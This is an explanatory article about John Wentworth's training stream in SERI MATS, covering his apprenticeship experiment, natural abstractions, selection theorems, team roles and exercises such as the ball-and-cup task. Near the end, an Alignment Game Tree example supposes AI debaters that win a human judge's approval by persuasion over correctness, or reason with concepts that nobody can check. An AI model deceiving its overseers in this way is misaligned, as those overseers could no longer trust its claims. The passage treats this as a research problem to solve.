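# John Wentworth's SERI MATS stream and its training in alignment research skill

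## What was Wentworth's training stream, and what research did it serve?

John Wentworth is an independent researcher in AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems, including those more capable than people, pursue what people intend. From summer 2022 to summer 2023 he was a mentor in SERI MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to alignment research with experienced researchers. SERI, the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, ran the early rounds. MATS stood for ML Alignment Theory Scholars, and the programme is now called MATS. A stream is the group of participants who work under one mentor. Wentworth used his partly to test whether deliberate exercises could turn newcomers into strong researchers on problems that nobody yet knows how to approach.

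### One apprentice, then three cohorts

The training began with a single private apprenticeship, before MATS and unconnected to it. In 2021 someone asked Wentworth what he would do with more funding, and his main answer was that he would take on an apprentice. About a month later Aysajan, who worked at a Canadian business school and had a doctorate in operations research, posted on the forum LessWrong asking whether anyone wanted an apprentice. Wentworth took him on and described the arrangement in *The Apprentice Experiment* (2021).

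MATS came a year later. SERI (2022) listed Wentworth as one of six mentors for the summer and planned four weeks of part-time reading, a two-week research sprint and eight weeks in Berkeley, from late July to mid-September. According to MATS's alumni profile *Johannes Treutlein*, the online part actually took five weeks, and the cohort had 31 scholars and 7 mentors. Wentworth had about a dozen of the scholars, by his own count in *Most People Start With The Same Few Bad Ideas* (September 2022), or more than a third of the cohort. He put them in teams of three and described his methods in *MATS Models*.

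The winter 2022–23 round was larger, with 58 participants and 17 mentors according to MATS's *Winter 2023*. SERI MATS (2022) announced six weeks of online training from 7 November, then two months in Berkeley for select scholars. A participant named Rohan recorded Wentworth's part of the training day by day in *Content and Takeaways from SERI MATS Training Program with John Wentworth*. The group met four days a week on Gathertown, an online meeting space, usually for about an hour. After an introductory week, they spent a week each on experiments, writing, theory and strategy, then a week wrapping up. That makes 24 sessions, much less training than the summer round's eight weeks in person.

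SERI MATS (2023) listed Wentworth as a mentor again when it opened applications for summer 2023, and Rocket, Gil and colleagues (2023) confirm in *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective* that he took part, as one of ten mentors returning from the previous winter. The summer cohort had 60 scholars and 15 mentors. MATS (2023) did not include him in its final mentor list for winter 2023–24. By May 2024, Vanessa Kosoy was the only mentor on MATS's *Agent Foundations* page, which covers the area closest to his. The detailed accounts of his exercises come from the first two cohorts.

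### Why he wanted to train researchers instead of finding them

Alignment is preparadigmatic, meaning that it has no agreed concepts, methods or list of problems yet. Wentworth held that preparadigmatic problems in different sciences resemble one another in a way that settled problems do not, because researchers have to find or create the kind of structure that students in a settled field are taught. If he is right, someone could specialise in "problems we don't understand", whatever the field. He hoped for an institute of such specialists, working on ageing and fusion energy as well as alignment.

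He had an argument for putting general skill ahead of specialist knowledge. Suppose specialist knowledge were what held a problem up. Then the specialists, who have that knowledge, could already make headway, and the problem would not be one that nobody understands. So the shortage must lie elsewhere. This moves a little fast. It establishes that the specialists' knowledge is insufficient, which is compatible with a solver needing all of it and something else besides. (By December 2024 Wentworth himself had come to doubt that training could stand in for years of technical study.)

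His case against simply hiring the right people is arithmetical. Say the work needs five skills, one person in ten has each, and the skills are independent. Then the share of people with all five is

(1/10)⁵ = 1/100,000,

and a sixth skill makes it one in a million. The number of people to test grows exponentially with the number of skills. Training grows much more slowly. If each skill takes three months to teach, five take fifteen months and six take eighteen, so long as learning one does not make another harder. Wentworth thought that most schools and companies get by on selection because they rarely need people who are good at many things at once.

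Real skills are correlated, though, and the argument is quite sensitive to this. If one person in ten still has the first skill, but anyone who has it has an even chance of the second, anyone with both has an even chance of the third, and so on, then one person in 160 has all five. A recruiter with a few thousand applicants can expect to find a couple of dozen such people. The claim that training effort grows linearly with the number of skills also assumes, without support from the arithmetic, that a teacher can bring an ordinary capable person up to the required level in each skill.

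The remaining reason is that some skills are what Wentworth called illegible, meaning so ingrained that people who have them would not think to mention them. This is why he wanted an apprentice and did not write a textbook. Students learn these skills by exposure, as the teacher demonstrates, the student tries, and the teacher corrects, ideally every day. Replying to a question under the post, Wentworth distinguished this from the more ordinary value of a mentor, who saves a student time by spotting mistakes early that the student could in principle have found alone. He thought one-to-one contact was basically the only way to pass on illegible skills. He also expected some benefit from Bloom's two-sigma effect, the educational finding that one-to-one tutoring beats other teaching by about two standard deviations, though he only suspected that illegible skill had anything to do with it.

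MATS shared Wentworth's belief in working closely with a mentor, but it selected participants much more heavily. SERI wrote that mentor time was the main constraint and that it would rather reject a strong participant than admit a weak one. Rocket and colleagues report that about 15% of 461 applicants were accepted in summer 2023, with rates for individual mentors between 0% and 31%. For his apprenticeship, Wentworth had originally meant to screen lightly and then choose at random, because an obviously gifted apprentice would teach him little about training. He admitted that even Aysajan was not a random draw, since few people publicly ask a forum for a master. The MATS participants had passed a much harder filter, so their later work is weak evidence about what the same exercises would do for people in general.

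### What the apprenticeship taught him

The plan was for Aysajan to spend some months on the kinds of projects Wentworth had worked on before turning to alignment full time. Alignment seemed too hard to practise on, not least because it gives so little feedback. One early exercise took the assumptions behind Cox's theorem, which derives the rules of probability from a few requirements on reasoning, and looked for systems other than probabilistic models that satisfy them. Aysajan was also to read through Wikipedia's lists of unsolved problems and every course description in MIT's or Caltech's catalogue. He and Wentworth spent a few days on writing and a couple more on how to model a change in India's farm subsidies, a problem from Aysajan's own research. From all this he was to choose ten or twenty hard problems to drive his projects.

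Wentworth set no measure of success in advance. He wrote that if the experiment went as well as he hoped, the result would be "quite obvious", and he saw no need to invent proxies. That is reasonable for someone deciding how to spend his own time, but other people have only his impressions to judge the result by.

Those impressions were mixed. In a later comment under *The Apprentice Experiment*, he said that the practice loop on hard problems never properly got going. He blamed this partly on how much freedom he had given Aysajan to choose what to work on, and thought he should have assigned problems, especially early, and left the skill of choosing them for later. They also covered a good deal of technical content before he noticed that Aysajan lacked the habit of keeping a prototypical example in mind, meaning a concrete, typical case, while following an abstract statement. He came to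 think this habit dramatically increases how much a person gets from technical study, so it should be taught first.

The last lesson is about group size, and Wentworth drew it by comparing the apprenticeship with his MATS teams. Given the same amount of his attention, about three people working on the same problems, basically full time and in one room, were far more focused than people in other arrangements. This is in slight tension with his original case for one-to-one contact. The comparison is also between a single apprentice and a few teams of different people doing different work, and Wentworth was the only judge. Still, the apprenticeship clearly shaped what followed. He had tried about half the exercises in *MATS Models* on Aysajan, and he designed others around weaknesses he had noticed while working with him.

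### The plan behind the training

Wentworth set out the research he wanted these people for in *The Plan* (2021), a set of questions and answers about his priorities. The first step is to clear up the fundamental confusions about agency, the property of systems that pursue goals. The second is "ambitious value learning", which means building an AI that correctly learns human values and optimises for them. His median guess was that artificial general intelligence would arrive in 10 to 15 years, and he gave the plan better than even odds of working in time.

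Wentworth used "confusion" to mean not knowing what a problem's subproblems are, which approximations hold and what can safely be ignored. Engineers know these things about putting a satellite into orbit, and can be confident that the same will be true of the next satellite, but nobody knows them about agency. For example, it is unclear whether a bacterium is an agent and, if so, whether it has a model of the world and what it wants. It is also unclear how to tell whether a trained neural network contains smaller agents. People can make up answers, but Wentworth saw strong reasons to think that most current answers would fail on the next kind of system.

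Wentworth argued that the usual engineering method of building something, seeing how it fails and trying again only helps someone who can recognise an improvement, and that for alignment we cannot yet do so. A glider builder, for example, will not reach the moon by extending the range of his gliders. Wentworth still wanted an engineering goal for his own work, because failed attempts to build amplifiers had produced the first decent understanding of semiconductors. His goal was a "thermometer of abstraction", a device that could reliably measure which concepts a system contains.

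He also explained why he expected to go faster than the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had worked on the theory of agency for years with slow progress. He complained that MIRI had mostly asked how to design an AI with certain guarantees, and had studied agents in general only on the side. For example, MIRI's tiling agents problem is how an agent can make copies of itself that keep its properties. To Wentworth this was plainly a baseline model of evolution, because adding small copying errors would introduce mutation and let researchers check the theory against living things. MIRI had set the problem up as proof systems proving things about their successors, a form that no one studying evolution would choose. He thought the general theory would be easier to find, since biology, economics and machine learning are full of agents to check it against. He added that MIRI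 was still the best organisation at this sort of work.

Wentworth's most important forecast was that within about five years, or around the end of 2026, the study of agency would stop being preparadigmatic and have a general roadmap and a set of tools. He said he based this on eyeballing the rate of progress and a gut feeling. He published an update to the plan each December from 2022 to 2024. The original plan describes two routes to that change, which are the two subjects he brought to his stream.

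### Natural abstractions

A natural abstraction is a summary of part of the world that many different learners would converge on because of how the world is structured. Wentworth put abstraction first because so many other questions depend on it. People care about trees and other people, and hardly at all about quantum fields. So anyone who wants an AI to care about the same things has to find what corresponds to them in the AI's internal model. This problem is called ontology identification, and it would be much easier if the AI's concepts tended to match ours.

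A coin's chance of heads is an example of such a summary. Suppose the chance is one of eleven values (0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%), but you don't know which. If you flip the coin 1,000 times, the share of heads will typically be within about 1.6 percentage points of the true chance, so you can almost always identify the value from that batch, or from another batch of 1,000. Once you know the value, the first batch no longer helps you predict the second. The chance of heads captures everything the batches have in common, and anyone who sees enough flips can find it.

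In later work with David Lorell, Wentworth made these two features into the definition of a natural latent. (A latent is a quantity that a learner infers without observing it directly.) Write X₁ and X₂ for the two batches and Λ for the bias. The conditions are:

- Mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ). Given the latent, the parts are independent.
- Redundancy: H(Λ | X₁) ≈ 0 and H(Λ | X₂) ≈ 0, where H is the uncertainty that remains. Either part alone nearly fixes the latent.

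These two conditions matter because they let two learners translate between their concepts. Suppose one learner has a latent Λ that satisfies mediation, and the other has a latent Λ′ that it can compute exactly from either part, so that Λ′ = f(X₁) = g(X₂). Given Λ, the two parts are independent, so f(X₁) and g(X₂) are independent too. Since they are the same quantity, and a quantity that is independent of itself cannot vary, Λ determines Λ′. If both latents meet both conditions, Λ′ also determines Λ, and each learner can translate the other's concept into its own. As with the coin, the conditions rarely hold exactly, but in a 2025 paper Wentworth and Lorell prove that the translation still approximately works when they nearly hold.

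Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner had published a long review of the natural abstractions work in March 2023, before these results. They distinguished two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that many different minds end up with similar abstractions. The second is that those abstractions are correctly described by a particular piece of mathematics about information that the environment repeats in many places. Wentworth's theorems at the time concerned the mathematics and provided little evidence about what a real brain or neural network learns. The reviewers also wanted more experiments and a clearer account of how the results would help with alignment.

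Natural latents partly answer this, since the theorem is about two learners and what one can guarantee about the other. But it assumes that both make the same predictions and divide the world into the same parts, and that their latents meet the required conditions. Only experiments can settle whether a trained network's concept of a person, for example, meets them. The theorem is progress because it gives the thermometer something definite to measure, but the thermometer still has to be built.

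### Selection theorems

The other route starts from the processes that produce agents. In *Selection Theorems*, Wentworth gave that name to results about what kind of agent tends to come out of a selection process, such as natural selection, AI training, or a market that rewards profit. "Kind" refers to the agent's basic make-up, for example what its goals are about or what form its model of the world takes.

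Repeated betting gives a simple case. Two bettors face a long run of even-odds bets, each of which they win 60% of the time. One always stakes 20% of her wealth and the other always stakes half. A win multiplies the cautious bettor's wealth by 1.2 and a loss by 0.8, so her typical growth per round is

1.2^0.6 × 0.8^0.4 ≈ 1.02, a gain of about 2%.

For the bold bettor it is

1.5^0.6 × 0.5^0.4 ≈ 0.97, a loss of about 3%.

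After 100 rounds with the expected 60 wins, she has about seven and a half times what she began with and he has about a thirtieth. His bets have the higher average return, 10% a round against her 4%, but that average depends on a few very lucky runs, which become rarer the longer the game lasts. Staking 20% is the best fixed share for these odds, by a rule John Kelly worked out in 1956. So a market that lets wealth compound for long enough will tend to fill up with people who bet roughly as she does, even if they don't know the rule. Someone who knew only the odds and the market could predict how the survivors behave.

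The results Wentworth wanted are harder to get. *Our Writings*, by the research group Dovetail, describes their general form as a proof that agents selected under some criterion have some property, such as having a model of the world. An old candidate is Conant and Ashby's 1970 Good Regulator Theorem, which claims that whatever regulates a system well must be a model of that system. People still dispute whether the proof shows this.

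Wentworth's favourite example in *The Plan* was modularity. Evolved organisms and trained networks both tend to have fairly separate parts, and he suspected that this results from how selection searches. Evolution and training find solutions that are broad, meaning that many nearby designs work about as well, and robust, meaning that they still work after small changes in the environment. There were informal arguments that this leads to modularity, good generalisation, compression of information and goal-directedness, but no good formal versions. He wanted proofs because a curve fitted to today's networks will probably fail on an unusual one, whereas someone who knows why modularity appears can work out whether the reason still applies.

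The participants practised directly on this material. In the first workshop in *MATS Models*, they open a blank document and write down everything they can think of about the systems that selection processes produce, including half-formed conjectures. They then use these notes in the exercises that follow.

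## How did the exercises train people to form and test ideas?

The blank-document exercise left each participant with many half-formed conjectures, a lot of them presumably wrong. In *MATS Models*, Wentworth treated sorting through such ideas as a question about information. There are vastly more possible theories than useful ones, so a researcher needs a lot of information to find a useful one, and that information has to come from somewhere. Information is measured in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers were equally likely, so each bit halves the number of candidates. Picking one theory out of a million takes about 20 bits, because 2²⁰ is roughly a million.

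Someone who experiments blindly will run out of time. If thirty factors might matter and each can be present or absent, there are 2³⁰ combinations, or about a billion. In *Science in a High-Dimensional World* (2021), Wentworth imagines early scientists who want to know what determines the speed of a sled. For all they know, it depends on the phase of the moon or on foxes running through the woods. Then they find that if they keep a dozen things the same, such as the slope and the weight of the sled, it reaches the same speed every time. That rules out the moon and the foxes, except for any influence they have through those dozen things. Researchers need theory to find the right dozen without trying every combination, and they need experiments to check whether the dozen is enough. Wentworth therefore wanted theory and experiment to go on side by side, and he built his teams around that.

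### Why a team had three people and three roles

Wentworth's model was the invention of the transistor, as Jason Crawford tells it in *Shuttling between science and invention*, on his blog The Roots of Progress. At Bell Labs, William Shockley's calculations predicted that an electric field would make a semiconductor amplify a signal. The devices showed about a thousandth of the predicted effect, sometimes in the wrong direction. John Bardeen explained the failure by proposing that the semiconductor's surface was trapping electrons. While the group was looking for a way around this, one experiment produced amplification for a reason nobody had expected. Explaining that result led Shockley to a new design, the junction transistor, which worked as the theory predicted.

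Crawford concluded that a laboratory needs researchers who can do both science and invention, as Shockley and Bardeen could. Wentworth thought such people were too rare to rely on, so he paired a theorist with an experimentalist. Each extra skill that one person must have makes that person much harder to find, a point he also made in arguing against relying on hiring.

The third role, the facilitator, comes from two other people. Wentworth took from Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, the claim that the hard part of theory, turning a vague intuition into a proof, involves at most two people, and that the second only helps the first to get the idea out, though he had not checked whether Soares would put it that way. The facilitator asks for examples, sums up what they have understood and restates the argument, but does not suggest ideas or raise objections, because a listener can easily replace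 a half-formed idea by accident with a clearer one of their own. *How to Play a Support Role in Research Conversations* explains that the questions help because the listener is trying to copy the picture in the speaker's head, which the speaker must first fill in.

Eli Tyre, another LessWrong writer, supplied the name "distillitator" for someone who is both a distiller (a person who explains ideas clearly) and a facilitator. Tyre was thinking of double crux, a method in which two people who disagree look for a question whose answer would change both their minds. Wentworth argued that distilling and facilitating are mostly the same skill of keeping your own picture of an idea matched to someone else's. One person could therefore draw out the theorist's ideas and write up the team's results.

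Wentworth also thought that at most three people can actively work on the same thing at once. A larger team has to divide the work, or someone ends up watching. He thought groups of four usually did no better than groups of three, and groups of five usually did worse because subgroups formed.

Wentworth did not want people to stick to their roles. Each person had to make sure their kind of work got done when nobody else was doing it. The theorist could write code while the experimentalist did the mathematics, but if nobody was doing the mathematics, the theorist had to do it or find someone willing and able. This partly matches Crawford's view, since everyone learns what the others' work involves.

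Wentworth found experimentalists the easiest to recruit, because a CV full of machine learning identifies them fairly well. Theorists were the hardest to spot, since they are often bad at explaining their ideas. MATS later used a different division, which yams, Jones and colleagues drew from 31 interviews with people in AI safety in early 2024. Connectors link theory with experiments, Iterators run experiments quickly and learn from them, and Amplifiers communicate and manage. Most Connectors can also design and run experiments, so they look more like Crawford's scientist-inventors than Wentworth's theorists. But yams and colleagues were mainly asking whom organisations wanted to hire, rather than how to make progress on a problem nobody understands.

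### From a vague idea to a claim

Wentworth became convinced that people should learn early to keep a prototypical example in mind after seeing his apprentice struggle with abstract statements. To practise, two people take the abstract of a technical paper from a field they don't know. After each sentence, one of them stops and describes a concrete case of what it might mean, guessing if necessary. The other complains that the case is too vague. Wentworth found that almost nobody complains enough, so he told people to overdo it. They then repeat the exercise with one person explaining an idea aloud.

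The winter group began with Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, according to Rohan's *Content and Takeaways from SERI MATS Training Program with John Wentworth*. The theorem is that if you move the points of a disk continuously, so that each ends up in the disk, at least one point ends up where it started. If you turn the disk, for example, the centre stays put. If you instead shrink the disk to half its size and slide it to the right by a quarter of its original radius, the point halfway between the centre and the right-hand edge ends up where it started, because the shrinking takes it in to a quarter of the radius and the slide takes it back out to a half.

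Anyone with this second case in mind would immediately reject a claim that the centre never moves. The physicist Richard Feynman, whom Wentworth quotes, caught mathematicians' mistakes this way, building up an example in his head as they listed their conditions. Examples also show why a condition is needed. If you turn a ring, every point moves, because there is a hole where the centre would be.

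In framing exercises, which grew out of Wentworth's daily discussions with Aysajan, participants take a concept and find three examples of it that don't resemble any they have thought of before. They then ask what the concept suggests is interesting about each example. One such concept is a stable equilibrium, a state that a system returns to after a disturbance, as a marble returns to the bottom of a bowl. An example is the number of buildings on fire in a city, which is usually close to zero, and which firefighters bring back down when it rises. One more fire therefore hardly affects the long-run number, but closing half the fire stations might.

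Wentworth gave two reasons for this exercise. People mostly fail to use a piece of mathematics because they don't notice that it applies, and unfamiliar cases train them to notice. Borderline cases also force them to work out which parts of the concept are essential.

The conjecture workshop draws on both skills. One person starts with an intuitive argument and tries to turn it into a mathematical conjecture, while a partner facilitates. Wentworth illustrated the steps with a party:

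1. Tell a concrete story. The host wants ten people in one room on a particular night. If each of them could spend the evening in a hundred ways, there are 100¹⁰ possible combinations, and nearly all of them are no use to him. Whenever he says something abstract, the facilitator asks for a physical example.
2. Make a concrete claim. All ten invitations have to give the same time and place. If half of them give a different one, the party fails. The facilitator keeps asking what the words correspond to physically.
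3. State it generally. To steer part of the world into a small set of its possible states, a system's actions must consistently "point in the same direction". The facilitator gets the speaker to repeat this slowly several times, gives each important thing in it a name, and asks what kind of thing it is, such as a number, a set or a function.
4. State it formally. In Wentworth's version, many of the host's actions must choose outcomes that score near the top on E[log P′(X)]. Here X is a state of the world, P′(X) is how probable that state is among those in which the party succeeds, and E is the average over what might happen. An action scores well if it tends to produce the sort of evening on which the party happens. The facilitator asks whether anything can vary in the story but not in the formal properties, or the other way round.
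5. "Wiggle" the example. The speaker imagines the party changing in every way the mathematics allows, and checks whether those are the ways it could really change. The facilitator asks about this but does not answer.

The last step can expose a gap. Suppose P′ covers parties at the host's flat and parties at a pub. In the story, all ten invitations can move to the pub together, but five can't move without the others. The formal statement captures this only if one scores each invitation with the other nine held fixed, and Wentworth's wording is ambiguous about this. When the pair find something vague like this, they go back to the story and start again.

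This workshop went wrong in the winter round, and Wentworth thought it was the only one he had really mishandled, apart from giving many of the workshops too little time. In a comment under Rohan's account, he wrote that a conjecture usually needs some properties that it assumes and others that follow from them. Many participants stopped once they had formally defined an intuitive concept, without claiming that anything followed from the definition. For example, "an isosceles triangle has two equal sides" is a definition, so there is nothing to prove, while "a triangle with two equal sides also has two equal angles" is a claim that someone could try to disprove.

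Wentworth had previously run the workshop for people who were selected differently and needed different kinds of help. The timetable may also have contributed. Earlier that week, the winter group had spent a session writing formal definitions of an agent's boundary, which is good practice for only the first half of a conjecture.

### Experiments that show more than yes or no

In the exercise on fast experiments, participants took an argument and thought of quick ways to probe it. Wentworth wanted them to find a way of looking at the system that would make it obvious whether the argument was true and might also reveal things nobody had thought to ask about. He wanted this instead of a direct test of the argument, because a yes-or-no answer gives at most one bit of information.

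His example was the singular values of a matrix. A matrix is a grid of numbers that turns one list of numbers into another, and its singular values are the factors by which it stretches inputs along a set of perpendicular directions. Suppose a researcher suspects that a neural network has a bottleneck that lets through only one number's worth of information. If the singular values at that point are 9, 0.1 and 0.05, she is right, because the output depends almost entirely on one direction of the input. If they are 9, 8 and 0.05, she is wrong, but she learns that two directions get through and can identify them from the corresponding vectors. A yes-or-no test would have returned the same "no" for 9, 8 and 0.05 as for 9, 8 and 7.

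Wentworth also thought that most yes-or-no experiments measure something other than what the experimenter intended. In *You Are Not Measuring What You Think You Are Measuring* (2022), he recalls testing changes to a start-up's sign-up pages. He and his colleagues thought they were learning which screens users liked, but he later found from the server logs that loading time mattered most, and that some of the changes had worked only because they hid the delay. He recommended measuring many things at once. As an illustration, he contrasted Edward Jenner's trial of the first vaccine, which led to no other vaccine for almost a century, with Louis Pasteur's work at the microscope, which led to several in quick succession.

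He takes this too far when he argues that experimenters who really do measure what they intend to can usually predict the result, and so learn nothing. Drug trials are a counterexample, because a good trial can measure whether a drug helps patients, and promising drugs often turn out not to. A reader also objected under the post that the more things you measure, the more of them will be correlated by chance. If you check 100 unrelated quantities at the usual 5% threshold, about five will look significant. So measuring many things is a good way to find a hypothesis, but a yes-or-no test on fresh data is still useful for checking it.

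In another exercise, participants asked what they should already see in the world if a claim were true. *A Compositional Philosophy of Science for Agent Foundations* (2026) credits *MATS Models* with this habit of using easily obtained evidence before running simulations or building anything.

In the winter round, participants trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits and calculated quantities such as its singular values. Two days later they ran more experiments and drew graphs to work out what they had measured. Rohan and some of the others found this hard and did not get far. The summer exercise had depended heavily on Wentworth telling each group whether its idea was a way of looking at the system or merely a test, so another teacher would struggle to run it from his description. He admitted that the exercise needed more work.

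In the runtime exercise, two people go through a program and estimate roughly how long each part will take, assuming a billion steps a second. They then check their estimates by running the program, so they don't need a judge. For example, the program might find the singular values of a matrix with 10 rows and 10,000 columns. One method begins by multiplying each row with every row, including itself. That makes 100 pairs with 10,000 multiplications each, or a million multiplications, which should take about a millisecond. The remaining work is on a 10 by 10 matrix and takes almost no time.

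If the programmer carelessly pairs up the columns instead, there are 100 million pairs with 10 multiplications each, which takes about a second. The next stage then works on a 10,000 by 10,000 grid, which takes about 10,000³ = 10¹² operations, or a quarter of an hour. The answer is the same apart from some extra zeros. Someone who roughly estimates the running time while writing the program will notice the mistake before running it.

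### The ball and the cup

One exercise required people to combine theory and experiment. Wentworth set up a toy-car track on a table, and groups had to tell him where to put a cup on the floor to catch a metal ball that rolled down the track and flew off the end. They could measure anything and test parts of the run, but they got only one full run. He meant the exercise as a metaphor for building powerful AI, where people may not get a second try.

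School physics suggests starting from energy. Say the track drops 50 cm and the ball leaves it horizontally, 75 cm above the floor. If all the energy goes into forward motion, the ball lands

2 × √(0.5 × 0.75) ≈ 1.22 m

from the end of the track. But a rolling ball also spins, and a solid one puts two sevenths of its energy of motion into spinning, which brings the distance down to 1.04 m. If the track bends and absorbs another tenth of the energy, the distance is 0.98 m, and a ball aimed at a cup 1.04 m away will probably miss.

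Wentworth and David Lorell described the exercise in *Lessons On How To Get Things Right On The First Try* (2023), using two characters based on several real participants. Alison allows for the ball's spin, sees the track bend, decides that this can't matter much, and misses. Robert films the ball and checks frame by frame that it falls as the equations predict. He then has Wentworth roll it down the track and stop it at the bottom, and measures its speed from the video. He doesn't need to understand the track, because bending, friction and spin affect where the ball lands almost entirely by changing its speed as it leaves the track. As with the sled, a little theory shows which quantity to measure so that the others can be ignored.

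In a comment under the post, Wentworth estimated the success rate at about 5–15% and attributed half of the successes to luck. One person left out a factor of two and happened to get the right answer. About half of those who estimated the speed from video succeeded, though Wentworth remembered only four such cases. One group measured the speed, calculated a different one, and averaged the two as a compromise between two members. A participant reported succeeding without video analysis by doing the standard calculation and then subtracting 10–15% to account for the bending.

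Several readers said they had considered measuring the speed but thought the rules discouraged it, and Wentworth then reworded the rules. If people at the workshops read the rules the same way, some may have failed because they were trying to follow them, and the exercise would not have measured what it was meant to measure.

### What experts keep track of

In the writing exercises, participants apply the same habits to communicating with readers. They edit a draft so that a concrete example comes before each abstract statement, and swap opening sentences with a partner for criticism. They read a famously successful paper, such as Claude Shannon's on information theory or one of Einstein's from 1905, and take notes only on the writing. In the winter round, they each chose a piece of mathematics slightly beyond them and drafted an explanation of it. A partner then read the draft and described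 the picture it brought to mind, so that the writer could compare it with the intended one.

Wentworth thought that in all these skills, the expert keeps track of extra information that an onlooker can't see, an idea he described in *What Are You Tracking In Your Head?* (2022). A programmer estimates the runtime, someone reading mathematics keeps an example in mind, and a writer guesses whether the reader is confused or bored. Wentworth suspected that this tracking accounts for most of the value of illegible skills, but he did not argue for it at length.

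Wentworth thought that experts can usually say what they are tracking once someone asks them. If he is right, illegible skills are easier to pass on than his case for one-to-one apprenticeship suggests. A student who asked Feynman how he caught errors might have got no useful answer, but one who asked what he was tracking would have heard about the examples. A student who knows what to track may still be unable to do it while working on something hard. Wentworth expected the technique to be most helpful to people with spare mental capacity, and someone who can barely follow an argument has little left for inventing examples.

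The summer training lasted three weeks. Wentworth wrote that people reported getting a lot out of doing each workshop once, but that he had no idea how many times they would need to repeat it or whether the workshops taught the skills in a lasting way at all.

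## How did participants learn to choose problems worth working on?

Someone can master all these skills and still spend years on the wrong problem, and Wentworth thought most newcomers to alignment did. In September 2022 he guessed that about 75% of those who came from machine learning first proposed some version of training an AI to help align AI. This AI might interpret another AI's internals, look for flaws in its plans, or help design an aligned system. People who knew less of the standard arguments suggested training an AI on human feedback, or fixing problems as they came up. More theoretical people tended to reinvent inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI works out what people want from what they do. Wentworth had started with a variant of that himself.

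He was answering people who wanted to fund nearly everyone willing to try alignment, much as venture capitalists back many start-ups and hope that a few succeed. That only works if the bets can fail separately. Suppose a funder backs 100 newcomers and each distinct idea independently has a 2% chance of working. If all 100 ideas are different, the chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%.

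If 75 people share one idea and the other 25 each have their own, there are only 26 distinct ideas, and the chance falls to 1 − 0.98²⁶ ≈ 41%.

Wentworth had the impression, based on what he called very limited data, that most newcomers took about five years to get from their first idea to something plausibly useful. He wanted funders to pay to get people through this stage quickly. He thought it helped to look for holes in your own plan and to have a second or third plan, which makes the first easier to give up. He noticed that philosophers got through this stage unusually fast. He thought people absorbed in the technical details of one approach were probably slower, and guessed that this was a problem at OpenAI and at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

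Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, objected that the common ideas weren't bad. Nobody could make them work yet, but he saw each as a whole research topic with open problems worth attacking, not as a plan for solving alignment. If he is right, the calculation above is wrong, because seventy-five people studying how one AI might check another could be making many different bets, as seventy-five cancer researchers would be. They would still share the risk that some flaw runs through the whole topic, so the strength of his objection depends on how likely such a flaw is.

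Someone in the same discussion worried that researchers drop ideas because they might fail, when they should drop only ideas that are certain to fail. Wentworth replied that surprises are certain in a new field, so a strategy that cannot withstand one will fail. Newcomers often answer an objection by saying that the particular failure is unlikely, but it is usually one example of a broad class of failures. If a plan can fail in fifty independent ways, each with a 5% chance, it has about an 8% chance of avoiding them all.

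Wentworth also thought that people often claim not to know whether something will work when there is plenty of evidence from close analogues. One reader answered that it is very hard to reason correctly without experiments, and that the community often dismisses ideas for the wrong reasons. Wentworth replied that nobody can prove much either way in a preparadigmatic field, so one or two people might pursue an unpromising idea while everyone else moves on. This is good advice for one person choosing a project, but as a rule for a whole field it depends on researchers being fairly good at telling which ideas are unpromising, and Hubinger and Wentworth disagreed about the most popular ideas.

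### Asking which problems matter

In the last week of the winter training, participants worked through questions inspired by Richard Hamming, a mathematician at Bell Labs. Hamming used to join the chemists at lunch and ask what the important problems in their field were. After a week or so he asked which important problems they were working on, and eventually why they were at Bell Labs if their work wasn't important.

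Before his first MATS cohort, Wentworth recommended a version of these questions in *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*: what are the most important problems in alignment, and how are you going to solve them? He thought the most common mistake among people entering the field was having no idea what the main obstacles were or how their work would help with them. He guessed that a large majority of people who could clearly answer both questions got funding.

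Wentworth also advised people to use knowledge that others in the field lack. He quoted the alignment researcher Adam Shimi, who had noticed that people looking for a direction nobody has tried usually pick the most obvious one. Wanting to be original doesn't help much if you have read the same things as everyone else. Wentworth himself had drawn on systems biology, economics and statistical mechanics.

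Finally, Wentworth told people to write down the reasoning that actually led them to their strategy, with plenty of examples. Arguments that someone thinks of after choosing a strategy can't improve that choice. Because the field has no shared concepts, other researchers and funders also can't follow the work unless its author explains why the problem seems central and why the chosen tools might solve it.

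Steven Byrnes, who also became an independent alignment researcher, replied that he had not aimed at anything major at first. In 2019 he took up alignment as a hobby, hoping eventually to write helpful comments on other people's posts. He gave an introductory talk, blogged about some original ideas that turned out to be bad, and then spent about a year of his free time on different ones before he applied for a grant. The fund rejected him, but someone passed his application on and another funder made him an offer. Byrnes thought that Wentworth's warning made sense for people seeking full-time funding, and that someone new to the field obviously won't have a good model of it yet.

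In *Content and Takeaways from SERI MATS Training Program with John Wentworth*, Rohan describes a first-day exercise in which participants paired up, found something about alignment that they disagreed on, discussed it for ten minutes, and then found a new disagreement with a new partner. Rohan noticed a lack of views to disagree with. Five weeks later, Rohan found the Hamming questions very useful but still felt unable to make great plans, partly from not knowing how to divide time between learning and research.

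### The Alignment Game Tree

Wentworth gave his own answer to the first Hamming question in *Principles for Alignment/Agency Projects*, which he wrote after giving the summer cohort feedback on their ideas. He thought the hard parts were mostly things like understanding agency better and understanding what goes on inside neural networks. By far the most common failure he saw was finding clever ways to avoid these problems. People proposed leaving them to a future AI, argued that there wasn't enough time, or worked on building the field so that somebody else would solve them. The last criticism is a little awkward because Wentworth ran a training programme himself, although he valued his own technical research more.

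A reader replied that the community was avoiding quite different problems, such as influencing policy and writing human values into software by hand. So newcomers who are told to work on the most important problem also need some way to find it.

Wentworth's way was to watch how weak ideas fail. In the Alignment Game Tree, one person lists strategies for alignment, others describe how each could fail, the first person patches the failures, and the others attack the patches. Here is how one short branch might go:

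- **Strategy:** Train two AIs to argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, and reward the winner. Lies should lose, because the opponent can expose them.
  - **Failure:** The judge may prefer the more persuasive side to the correct one.
    - **Patch:** Make the debaters narrow their disagreement until it turns on one small claim that the judge can check.
      - **Failure:** The claim may involve a concept that the judge doesn't have. For example, an AI might predict that an alloy will crack from some feature of the metal that no engineer has ever named.
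        - **Patch:** Have the AI translate the concept into terms that the judge understands.
          - **Failure:** Nobody knows how to check the translation against the concept inside the AI.
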